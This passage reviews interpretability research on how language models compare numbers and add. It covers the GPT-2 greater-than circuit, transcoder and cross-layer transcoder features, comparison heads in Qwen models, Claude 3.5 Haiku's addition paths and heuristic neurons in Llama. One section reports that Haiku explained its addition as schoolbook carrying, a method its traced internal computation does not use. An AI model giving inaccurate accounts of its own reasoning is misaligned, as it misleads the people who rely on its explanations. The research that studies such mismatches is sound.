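Even in this task, the best case for upper-layer localisation, the features for the operand are near the bottom of the model. In a fuller version of the circuit, Hanna and colleagues traced what the attention heads read at the start year's token and found that it comes mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. When they also restricted this part of the model to those components, the probability difference fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 71.5%.

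Hanna and colleagues also plotted the vectors entering the MLPs along their two main directions of variation. The vectors lie in order of start year, which looks like a convenient format for comparing numbers, but most of the model's behaviour survives without this ordering. Removing the two directions changed performance little, and erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

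The circuit is a mechanism for continuing with a larger number, and GPT-2 sometimes applies it in the wrong place. Restricted to the original circuit, the model keeps 98.8% of its performance on sentences saying that something "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", 88.9% on price ranges, and 67.8% on a rising list of years. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises the last figure to 90.3%. However, GPT-2 uses the same circuit for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts later years. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLPs might, for instance, hold a lookup table of which years follow which.

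### Neurons and transcoder features in layer 10

Because MLP 10 has the largest direct effect, Hanna and colleagues examined its 3,072 neurons. Patching most of them one at a time had almost no effect. None of the important ones computes "greater than" alone, and none could, because a neuron only adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the scores of the possible completions. The start year can make that pattern stronger or weaker but cannot change its shape. The correct shape depends on the start year, since 40 is a valid completion after 1732 but not after 1745.

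Several neurons together can produce a cutoff that shifts with the start year, because different neurons are active for different start years. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 combine to give a rough version of "greater than", and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, asked whether transcoder features would describe MLP 10 more compactly than neurons. Their transcoder had 24,576 features, 32 for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. They ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied across the prompts. They set all but the top k to zero and measured the probability difference for each k from 1 to 100.

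With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. Each of the three features that varied most is active for start years in a certain range, promotes the years that follow and suppresses the years before. To work out which start years activate a feature, Dunefsky and colleagues traced its connections through head 1 of layer 9 down to features in layer 0. This confirmed the route that path patching had found.

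At the 24th feature, the transcoder's performance dropped sharply, and the neurons did better. That feature promotes all the two-digit years about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues plotted the results again without it, but one would not know to exclude it without first seeing the drop. Part of the problem is that the features were ranked by variation, and a feature can vary a lot without helping. The transcoder also never matched the original model's performance, whereas the full set of neurons matches it by definition because it is the original MLP.

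The comparison may be slightly biased against the neurons. Most transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Many neurons probably have a steady level of activity that doesn't depend on the year, and setting them to zero removes that as well. Patching in activations from a prompt whose year ends in 01, as in the earlier work, leaves it in place.

The transcoder adds detail about layer 10, which researchers already knew was important. Dunefsky and colleagues did not run the same test on the other MLPs, so the short list of features in layer 10 is not evidence that other layers lack similar ones.

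### What a cross-layer transcoder finds

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the task with a CLT covering all of GPT-2 small. Goodfire wanted to see whether a CLT would recover a mechanism that others had already worked out. The CLT had 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers, 589,824 in total. An average of 79 features were active (its L0), and its token accuracy was 59%, presumably the share of cases in which the model with its MLPs replaced still predicts the same token.

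They drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest-scoring completions, they took the 16 features at the final token with the strongest direct edges to that completion. This gave 160 features, fewer after removing duplicates. They then varied the start year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promoted each possible completion:

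effect of a feature on completion t = a · (Σ d(ℓ)) · u(t)

Here a is the feature's activation, d(ℓ) is what the feature writes to layer ℓ (summed over all the layers it writes to), and u(t) is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of t. Each feature gets a heatmap with start years on one axis and completions on the other.

Goodfire shows nine features, chosen by hand because they were clear or interesting. It states that feature 425104 is in layer 8, which matches the result of dividing 425104 by 49,152 and rounding down. If the features are numbered consecutively from layer 0, the same calculation gives the layers of the other eight.

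| Feature | Number ÷ 49,152 | Layer | What its heatmap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349410 | 7.11 | 7 | Active only for start year 11; promotes numbers around 11 |
| 399423 | 8.13 | 8 | For odd start years, promotes even numbers and suppresses odd ones |
| 402486 | 8.19 | 8 | For start years below 27, promotes low numbers and suppresses high ones |
| 407684 | 8.29 | 8 | Promotes numbers above about 15 |
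| 425104 | 8.65 | 8 | Promotes numbers above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 451291 | 9.18 | 9 | Promotes numbers above 39 for some start years and does nothing for others |
| 456115 | 9.28 | 9 | Promotes multiples of 5 and suppresses most of their neighbours |
| 461858 | 9.40 | 9 | Active only for start years 6 to 14; promotes about 10 to 30 and suppresses higher numbers |
| 475549 | 9.68 | 9 | Active mostly for start years ending in 1; promotes numbers ending in 2 |

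Feature 425104 has the strongest edge to the completion "18". The texts that activate it most are full of dates, and it tends to respond to the later ones, including a date in Roman numerals. Feature 407684 responds just before the largest number in a series, whether the numbers are years, prices or percentages. Both look like general features for larger numbers.

Features 461858 and 349410 are much narrower. Goodfire suggests there may be many more like 461858, each handling a small range of start years, and compares the narrowest ones to special-case lookups. Dunefsky and colleagues saw a similar pattern in layer 10, where each feature covered its own range.

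Some of the features don't seem to help with the task. Feature 402486 works against it by favouring small numbers, yet it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. The parity feature, 399423, ranked sixth of 146 for the completion "20". In ordinary text it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example at the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire takes this as a sign that the feature represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one instance, but this interpretation rests on one heatmap and a set of example texts.

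### Do the nine features show late localisation?

By this calculation, eight of the nine features read in the last third of the layers, and the ninth reads just below it. Goodfire also notes that the greater-than features are often in later layers. This pattern is consistent with the earlier circuit but may not confirm it, because the selection method would favour late layers even if important features sat lower down.

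A feature's direct edge to the logits doesn't measure its effect through other features. For example, patching MLP 8's direct path reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs reduced it by 39%, so a ranking by direct effect would miss most of MLP 8's contribution. Features that prepare the comparison are likely to be in earlier layers than those that complete it, and such a ranking will place them low or leave them out.

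Looking only at the final token further limits the layers where year-dependent features are likely to appear. In the 2023 circuit, the lowest attention heads that move the start year to that token are in layer 5. Features that depend on the year should therefore be rare at the final token below layer 5, even if there are many at the start year's own token. Four of the remaining seven layers are in the last third of the model. Goodfire used only the final token so that it could compare its heatmaps with the earlier ones, and notes that this leaves out interactions between positions.

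The selection rule favours high layers, but the CLT may favour low ones, since it can place features too low, as Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. None of the nine features reads at layer 10 or 11, although MLP 10 had the largest direct effect in the path-patching experiments. A feature that reads at layer 8 or 9 may write mostly to layer 10, but the heatmaps cannot show this because they add up everything a feature writes. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

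Nine hand-picked features are also a small part of the list. Counting the features in each layer across the whole list would be more informative, and the feature numbers make this easy.

The choice of prompt is another weakness. After 1711, 88 of the 100 possible completions are valid (12 to 99), so almost any feature that promotes large numbers will help, even if it has nothing to do with comparison. After 1790, only nine completions are valid, and a general preference for large numbers would no longer be enough. Goodfire acknowledges that combining several prompts might remove distracting features.

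Goodfire was also puzzled that the heatmaps and the example texts disagreed. In the texts, feature 425104 seems to respond to the later of several dates, but in its heatmap the start year makes little difference, so the feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 1790. The argument about single neurons applies here too. The formula multiplies a fixed pattern of scores by the feature's activation, so no single feature could have a cutoff that changes with the start year. The texts show when a feature is active, and the columns of the heatmap show what it promotes. Feature 425104 may well detect contexts that call for a larger number, while other features set the limit.

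Feature 349410 has the opposite mismatch. Its heatmap is empty except for start year 11, but the feature responds in many kinds of text just before numbers under 30. The heatmap covers only one sentence with different years filled in, so it may not show the other contexts.

The nine features may still be important, but Goodfire reports no ablation of them, so their causal role is only inferred from the weights. An experiment to settle the question would select features from prompts with many different start years, count their indirect effects, and include every token position. It would then swap activations between prompts, for example by running the sentence with 1711 while giving the selected features in layers 8 to 11 the values they have for 1760. If these features carry the comparison, the completions from 12 to 60 should lose their probability.

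The more informative half of the experiment is a version of the rescue test that sets the selected features in layers 0 to 7 to their values for 1760 while holding those in layers 8 to 11 at their values for 1711. If the cutoff moves from 11 towards 60, the claim that the relation sits in the last third is wrong. Repeating the test with a separate transcoder for each layer would show whether the result depends on where the CLT places its features.

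### Numerical comparison in larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and other models might compute "greater than" in different places. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", so the models had to answer "Yes" or "No" instead of producing a larger number. All six were at least 98% accurate.

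Each question had a partner with the two numbers swapped, which reverses the answer. While a model processed the "No" version, Bhardia and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the "Yes" version. They measured how far this moved the answer's score toward its value in the "Yes" version, where 0 means no change and 1 means it reached that value. They also plotted the residual stream at the last token along its two main directions of variation and looked for the first layer at which the "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups.

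| Model | Layers | Strongest head: layer and effect | Second strongest head: layer and effect | Layers completed when the groups separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17, 0.32 | 17, 0.28 | 18 (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24, 0.37 | 24, 0.20 | 25 (69%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22, 0.33 | 23, 0.17 | 23 (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18, 0.22 | 20, 0.13 | 19 (68%) |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 32 | 15, 0.23 | 13, 0.09 | 13 (41%) |
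| Gemma2-9B-instruct | 42 | 25, 0.08 | 38, 0.07 | 18, partly (43%) |

In the four Qwen models, one or two heads stand out, and the groups separate immediately after the layer that contains them, near the start of the last third of the layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads were the strongest for two-, four- and eight-digit numbers. Pushing either head's output along its main direction of variation shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the push, and often reversed the answer.

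Bhardia and colleagues also traced connections to and from these heads. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both of them. One is the main input to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and the other is the main input to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". The features that promote the answer therefore sit well above the heads that carry the result of the comparison. In GPT-2 small, attention only delivers the start year, and the MLPs make the comparison and promote the answer. The tasks may explain some of this difference, because answering "Yes" or "No" requires a single decision, while completing a year requires scores for a hundred possible endings.

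The groups separate much earlier in Llama and Gemma, before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads amplify an existing signal and that the computation is spread over many components. The patching results support this for Gemma, where no head has an effect above 0.08. They are less convincing for Llama, whose strongest head has about 2.6 times the effect of the next, a higher ratio than in any of the four Qwen models. The early separation is better evidence that Llama differs.

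The resemblance among the Qwen models is also limited. The strongest connection between two heads had an effect of 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The evidence that the models share a prominent head at a similar relative depth seems stronger than the evidence that they share a circuit.

The plots also don't prove that the comparison first arises at the layer where the groups separate. Two directions capture only the largest differences between prompts, and the answer could already be present in a smaller difference at an earlier layer. In the patching experiment, swapping the numbers changes both the answer and which number comes first, so a head that merely carries the operands could also have a large effect. The same-result control that Stolfo and colleagues used for arithmetic would help here. It involves patching between two questions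 with different numbers but the same answer, and checking which heads still have an effect.

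## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A rough sense of size is mostly enough for GPT-2 small to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", because dozens of two-digit endings are acceptable, but "36+59=" has only one right answer, 95. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the sum's approximate size and its last digit along separate paths and then combine them. Ameisen and colleagues traced these paths in Haiku and in their 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that one of the same features is also used in tables and journal citations. The two studies give good evidence about what the features do, but much less about which layers they are in.

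### Reading an operand plot

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the "calc:" prefix, but the 18-layer model adds much better with it. To find out what a feature does, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activation at the "=" sign. An operand plot shows the results on a 100-by-100 grid, with one operand on each axis.

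Problems with the same total lie on one diagonal, because adding 1 to one number and taking 1 from the other leaves the total unchanged. The table lists the patterns that matter for 36+59. The counts are calculated from the conditions alone, and real features don't match these patterns exactly.

| Condition for the feature to be active | Pattern in the operand plot | Problems that meet it, out of 10,000 |
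|---|---|---|
| The second number is in the 50s | One band, ten cells wide | 1,000 |
| The second number ends in 9 | Ten evenly spaced stripes | 1,000 |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Regularly repeating dots | 200 |
| The first number is near 36 and the second near 60 | One blurred spot | Depends on the width |
| The sum ends in 5 | Twenty parallel diagonals | 1,000 |
| The sum ends in 95 | Two diagonals, for 95 and 195 | 100 |
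| The sum is near 92 | One broad diagonal band | Depends on the width |

The plot distinguishes features that would look the same on a single example. The sum 36+59 activates both a feature for the digit pair "6 and 9" and a feature for "the sum ends in 5", but 37+58, which also makes 95, activates only the second.

Another plot shows how much a feature directly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. For features at the operands' own tokens, a further plot shows how strongly the embedding of each number from 0 to 99 drives the feature. What activates a feature can differ from what it promotes. For example, the feature for the digit pair "6 and 9" is active on a lattice of problems but promotes every answer that ends in 5.

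### From two operands to one sum

The graph for 36+59 starts at the tokens for the two numbers. At "36" there are features for 36, numbers near 30 and numbers ending in 6. At "59" there are features for 59, numbers near 59 and numbers ending in 9. Attention carries this information to the "=" sign, where most of the computation happens.

One group of features at the "=" sign represents what the model has to add. One feature stands for "add a number ending in 9", and another for "add a number near 57". Each depends on a single operand, so its operand plot shows stripes.

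The next group are lookup features, which are active when both operands meet a condition, like entries in an addition table. One is for the digit pair "6 and 9", one for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and one for a number near 40 plus a number near 50. They receive input from the "add" features and, through attention, from the operands' tokens. The model needs this step because no feature can compute a general property of the sum directly from the separate operands.

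Among the lookup features, the digit pair activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5", and the approximate pairs activate one for "the sum is near 92". Both then contribute to a feature for "the sum ends in 95", which promotes the answer. The numbers in the approximate labels are only rough centres, so their sums (36 plus 60 is 96, and 40 plus 50 is 90) differ from the true sum of 95.

Ameisen and colleagues describe three paths, one for the last digit and two approximate ones, of low and moderate precision. Lindsey and colleagues describe a single approximate path alongside the last-digit path, as does *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about the two papers.

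The last digit and an approximate sum are enough to identify the answer because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is 92, the nearest such number is 95. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same answer, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. Adding up scores has the same effect as explicitly choosing the nearest candidate. Suppose, with invented scores, that the last-digit path adds 3 points to every number ending in 5, and the approximate path adds 4 points to 92, 3 to 95 and 1 to 85. Then 95 has 6 points, while 92 and 85 have 4 each.

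The simplified graph has no node for a carry, although carrying is the main difficulty in the schoolbook method. If one number is in the 30s and the other in the 50s, the sum can be anywhere from 80 to 98, so a last digit of 5 could mean either 85 or 95. A carry would determine which is right, but in Haiku the finer approximate features seem to do this instead, because "near 36" and "near 60" contain some information about the last digits.

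Haiku described a different method when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the "95" in that conversation, they found the same operand, "add", lookup and sum features as before. The explanation is therefore poor evidence that Haiku has a separate carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a different process.

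This can be consistent with Yan's finding that a linear probe can decode carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The digit pair "6 and 9" already implies a carry, so a probe could decode the carry from lookup features even if the model never represented it separately.

### Suppressing one path at a time

To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself, keeping attention patterns fixed, and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. According to the text, they set each feature to the negative of its original activation, but a figure caption gives a factor of −2. The two agree only if the caption means that they added −2 times the original activation. Neither paper's text gives the range of layers for the interventions on addition. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Choosing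 the range this way can show that a path exists, but not which layers matter most.

| Features suppressed | Effect on later features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The whole last-digit path falls, and "near 92" mostly survives | 98 instead of 95 |
| Second number ends in 9 | Same as above | 91 instead of 95 |
| First number near 30, or second near 59 | The approximate lookup features, "near 92" and "ends in 95" fall, and the last-digit path survives | Not stated in the text |
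| The digit pair "6 and 9" | Not stated in the text | Spreads over a range of 5 |
| The sum ends in 95 | Not stated in the text | Spreads over a wider band |

Suppressing features on either path leaves the other mostly intact. If the interventions had merely disrupted Haiku's ability to add, they should have impaired both paths. The wrong answers, 98 and 91, also fit the graph because both keep the correct tens digit, which the approximate path can still supply.

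The wrong last digits are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 plus 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

Suppressing the digit pair is more informative. Without the last digit, the model should have only a rough estimate of the sum, and its answers did spread over a narrow range. The two-path account also requires a narrow range, because the last digit can't always determine the sum if the estimate covers more than ten consecutive numbers.

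The direct effects in the table, such as the fall in the digit-pair feature when "ends in 6" is suppressed, are a weak test for the reason given earlier. The model's answer is a stronger test because it could have been different, and Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on output the most important kind of validation. They also chose the labels and groupings in their own paper before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to improve the results.

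Within the range of layers that the experimenter alters, anything the dictionary fails to capture keeps its value from the original problem. This makes the changed answers more impressive, because the suppression has to overcome a remainder that may still push the output towards 95.

### Beyond a single problem

The interventions concern one sum, but Ameisen and colleagues also looked for the same structure across all 10,000 problems. They selected the features that were active on at least 10 of them and calculated the direct weight from each feature s to each later feature t:

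weight(s→t) = ( Σ d_s(ℓ) ) · e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is what s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The sum runs over the layers from the one where s reads to the one just below t. The weight is the same for every prompt and leaves out effects that pass through attention.

The comparison is useful because it is restricted to addition features. Among millions of features, many pairs have a large weight but are never active together, so the weight has no effect on the model's behavior. Most connections among the addition features made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for "6 and 9" and for "7 and 8". For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues published the connections among 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit problems.

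The features differ in role and precision. Some respond to exact conditions, such as a particular last digit or a range of exactly ten numbers. Others respond to fuzzy ranges between 2 and 50 wide. Many features respond to a number's last one or two digits, and a few to whether it is odd or even or to its remainder after division by 5, 25 or 50. Some respond to how a number is written, such as whether it starts with 51, but these have little influence on the answer. Other features are active on nearly every addition problem.

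The 18-layer model has similar families of features, but they are less precise. It gets 98.6% of the problems right, compared with 100% for Haiku, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the lower precision may explain the difference. Similar rules of thumb appear in the neurons of open-weight models.

The weights suggest that the mechanism seen in 36+59 is general. But they describe the dictionary, and nobody has reported interventions on a large sample of sums in Haiku.

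### The same lookup feature outside explicit sums

Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text for places where the feature for the digit pair "6 and 9" was active. Often there was no addition sign, but there was usually still a reason for the next number to end in 5.

One text was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another text was a table of costs that rose by a little under $9,000 a month, so the thousands went from 26 to 35.

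The third kind of example, academic citations, is the least obvious. A citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* continues with the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year:

1959 + 36 = 1995

The graph for this citation contained five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from simple sums. It also contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The features for years ending in 0 supply the missing digit, because the year before such a founding date ends in 9.

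To test the lookup feature's role, Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed it. This had only a weak direct effect on the answer, but the indirect effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the prediction. They then replaced the feature with the lookup feature for two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 plus 9 is 18, the year should now end in 8, and the model changed its answer from 1995 to 1998.

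This is probably the most convincing of the addition experiments, because the specific wrong answer could be predicted before the swap and the text doesn't look like arithmetic. But it involves only one citation, and no comparable interventions are described for the astronomical measurements or the cost table.

The result of a lookup can also be an intermediate step. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 plus 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum, but features that respond to the form of the expression help direct that result into a further calculation, which leads to 27. Lindsey and colleagues base this account on the graph, which they call suggestive.

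If this account is right, the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result. In Llama 3.2-3B, early decoding often revealed such results, but nobody tested whether the answer depended on them. Replacing the features for 4 plus 5 with those for 4 plus 6 would test this in Haiku. If the model uses the 9, the answer should change from 27 to 30.

### An order without layer numbers

The graph shows which features feed which others. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature can directly influence only features that read at a higher layer. The path for the last digit therefore needs at least four layers at the "=" sign, provided that the same feature carries each link on to the next:

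"add a number ending in 9" → "6 and 9" → "the sum ends in 5" → "the sum ends in 95"

On its own, the order of the four steps is compatible with all three hypotheses about where mathematical features sit. In an 18-layer model, the steps could all fit in the last third, which has six layers, or in a narrow band lower down, or they could be several layers apart.

In the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published for Haiku, a node's height shows the length of the longest path connecting it to the token embeddings, so a higher node is not necessarily in a higher layer. A node four steps up must read from a point at least four layers into the model, but that point could be near the last layer. Two nodes at the same height can also be in very different layers.

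Neither paper's text gives the layers where the groups of addition features appear, although Ameisen and colleagues arrange nodes by layer in their interactive graphs, including the one for the 18-layer model. For Haiku, the papers describe depth only in relative terms, such as "first layer" or a fraction of the way up.

| Kind of feature | What the papers report about its depth |
|---|---|
| Responds to the "=" sign and promotes "simple" numbers | Some in the first layer |
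| Represents an operand | Early, for one feature that detects numbers near 30 |
| Represents a number to add | Above the operand features |
| Looks up a pair of digits or approximate sizes | Above the "add" features |
| Represents the sum's last digit or approximate size | Above the lookup features |
| Represents the full answer | Almost none before the very last layers |

The "simple" numbers in the first row are small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others, such as 360. The features that promote them are related to arithmetic, sit at the very bottom of the model and can influence the output directly. The full answer appears only near the top, as it did in Yan's probes, so different kinds of mathematical feature sit at very different depths in the same model. The lookup features and the partial results matter most to the question of where Haiku adds, but the published evidence gives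 only their place in the order.

The reuse of lookup features slightly narrows the range of layers where they could sit. A CLT feature reads at the same layer in every text. If the "6 and 9" feature is used in the *Polymer* citation, the model must have retrieved the journal's founding date and combined it with the volume number below that layer, so the feature is unlikely to be in the lowest layers. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the multiplication has to happen in a layer above the lookup for 4 plus 5, so that lookup feature can't be in the last layer. These limits are inferred from how the features are used rather than measured, and they still allow a wide range.

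They also depend on whether the model has several copies of the same mechanism. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts* pointed out that a transformer can't go back to a layer it has already passed. If the model works out that a strange-looking task is really addition by trying addition on a few examples, and then adds two new numbers, it needs addition features at two depths. The reader asked how often the model re-implements a capability across its layers, which is still an open question for Haiku. A claim that addition sits in only one place depends on the answer.

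### What the interventions leave untested

The addition interventions suppressed features in groups defined by their role, such as all the selected features for "the sum ends in 5". None of them suppressed parts of a group separately by layer, suppressed equivalent features outside a claimed set of layers, or restored the later features after suppressing the earlier ones. Neither paper reports how the effect of an addition intervention changed with the layers it covered, although Ameisen and colleagues did report this for the "Analytics" features in the "DAG" example. The addition interventions therefore support a claim about what a group does, but not about whether it matters which layers its features are in.

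Even if the papers listed every feature's layer, the list would describe the CLT's dictionary more directly than the model. In the 18-layer model, the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. A CLT can merge these repeated steps into one feature, so a feature for "the sum ends in 5" that reads at one layer might represent work that the model's MLPs do at many layers. Lange and colleagues also describe a bias towards low layers, which could make Haiku's CLT place the digit-pair and last-digit features too low.

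The features don't capture all of the computation. On general text, the largest CLT for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the largest one for the 18-layer model. The missing share may be quite different for addition, and neither paper gives a figure for the graph of 36+59. Ameisen and colleagues do score a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". It scored 0.80 on a measure that counts partial explanations and 0.61 on one that counts only complete explanations, where 1 would mean that errors played no part.

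In the published Haiku graphs, Lindsey and colleagues also merge the errors from all layers into a single node for each token. A reader can see that something is missing at the "=" sign, but not from which layers. If a graph shows no addition feature in some layers, that is therefore weak evidence that the model does no addition there.

The papers also present selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The interventions independently support the account of 36+59, so this success rate doesn't imply that the account has only a one in four chance of being right. But the method probably works best when a few strong features account for most of the computation. If Haiku also adds using many weak features scattered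 across its layers, these graphs are likely to miss them.

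## Arithmetic neurons across the layers of open-weight models

The published evidence on Haiku gives the order of the addition features but not their layers. In open-weight models, anyone can examine individual neurons, and a neuron's position is unambiguous because it reads and writes in the same layer. Studying neurons instead of transcoder features may lose little, since most transcoder features that matter for addition seem to copy single neurons. Several studies, mostly of Llama 3 models, have found large numbers of arithmetic neurons over ten or more layers. But most of these studies searched only layers chosen in advance, so they provide limited evidence about the others.

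### From whole modules to neurons

The earliest of these studies is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues first posted in 2024. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on problems such as "226−68=". Like Stolfo and colleagues, they patched one MLP or attention head at a time with its output from a different problem, such as "21+17=".

The MLP in layer 0 mattered at the tokens for the operands and the operator, while MLPs in the middle and late layers mattered at the "=" sign. Only a few attention heads had much effect. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the "=" sign, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the information that earlier attention had brought to the tokens these heads read, performance did not change. Each head therefore carries information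 about a single token, and the model brings the operands together only at layers 15 and 16, as does Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down version of it.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(full model) − S(nothing))

where S is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, and "nothing" means that every component has its average value. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operators, with only six heads for addition, subtraction and division and 20 for multiplication. But it included all 32 MLPs, so this score doesn't show which of them the model could do without.

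Nikankin and colleagues narrowed the search with linear probes and found that the answer could be decoded at the "=" sign with high accuracy from layer 16 onwards. They then patched individual neurons in layers 16 to 31 and kept the 200 most influential in each layer for each operator, which came to 3,200 neurons per operator, or about 1.5% of the total. Faithfulness stayed high when they replaced the activations of all the other neurons in those layers with their averages.

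This is good evidence that a small share of the late-layer neurons is enough, but not that the important ones are evenly spread across layers. Because 200 neurons were taken from every layer, the selection would be even whether or not layer 17 contributes far more than layer 30. Ranking the neurons from all the layers together would have shown whether it does.

### What a heuristic neuron does

Nikankin and colleagues use the term "heuristic neuron" for a neuron that is active when the problem fits a simple pattern. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. These problems form a diagonal band on a plot of the two operands, and the neuron's output raises the scores of numbers in the 150 to 180 range.

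The neuron helps with 226−68 = 158, but it cannot identify 158 on its own. A neuron for results ending in 8 narrows the candidates to 158, 168 and 178, and neurons for other ranges or remainders can separate those. Each neuron raises the correct answer's score a little. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". It resembles the way Haiku combines approximate size and last digit, but with many more overlapping conditions.

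A direct heuristic depends on both operands and promotes the matching results. For example, neuron 12439 both represents a property of the result and promotes answer tokens. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its output often feeds later neurons instead of promoting an answer.

Llama's neurons can also detect in one step that two separate operands add up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues ruled this out for features that apply a threshold to a single weighted sum. A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one through a nonlinear function that shrinks negative values towards zero. Suppose the operands add up to s, the first weighted sum is s − 4 and the second is 6 − s. The product is zero when s is 4 or 6 and positive when s is 5. The minimum number of layers for addition may therefore be smaller when we count neurons instead of dictionary features.

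To classify the neurons, Nikankin and colleagues listed the problems that a heuristic should cover and compared them with the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For direct heuristics, they also considered how strongly the neuron promoted the correct answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they classified the neuron under that heuristic. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic.

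Setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero left accuracy at an average of 56% on problems the heuristic covered and 86% on problems it did not. For multiplication the gap was smaller, at 80% and 89%. Some of the damage was therefore specific to the heuristic. The model still solved many of the covered problems, partly because other heuristics also promote the right answer and partly because many neurons miss some of the problems they should cover.

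In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues started from each problem and removed neurons from several heuristics that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The neurons therefore matter jointly, but the experimenters removed them from all the selected layers at once, so the contribution of any one layer is unknown.

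### Separate neurons for separate digits

The heuristics may have more structure than the word "bag" suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models use largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. To find them, they ran 1,000 three-digit additions without carries and calculated a Fisher score for each neuron and digit position:

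F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Each class c is a pair of digits in that position, such as 7 and 1. The class contains n_c problems, on which the neuron's activation has mean μ_c and variance σ_c². The overall mean is μ. A high score means that the neuron's activation differs between digit pairs but stays similar for problems with the same pair.

Here is an invented neuron, measured on four problems:

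| Problem | Units | Tens | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347+231 | 7+1 | 4+3 | 2.4 |
| 267+421 | 7+1 | 6+2 | 2.0 |
| 341+232 | 1+2 | 4+3 | 0.8 |
| 261+422 | 1+2 | 6+2 | 1.2 |

Grouping by units gives class means of 2.2 and 1.0, an overall mean of 1.6, and a variance of 0.04 in each class, so the score is (4 × 0.36) / (4 × 0.04) = 9. Grouping by tens gives both classes a mean of 1.6, so the score is 0. This neuron therefore belongs to the units group.

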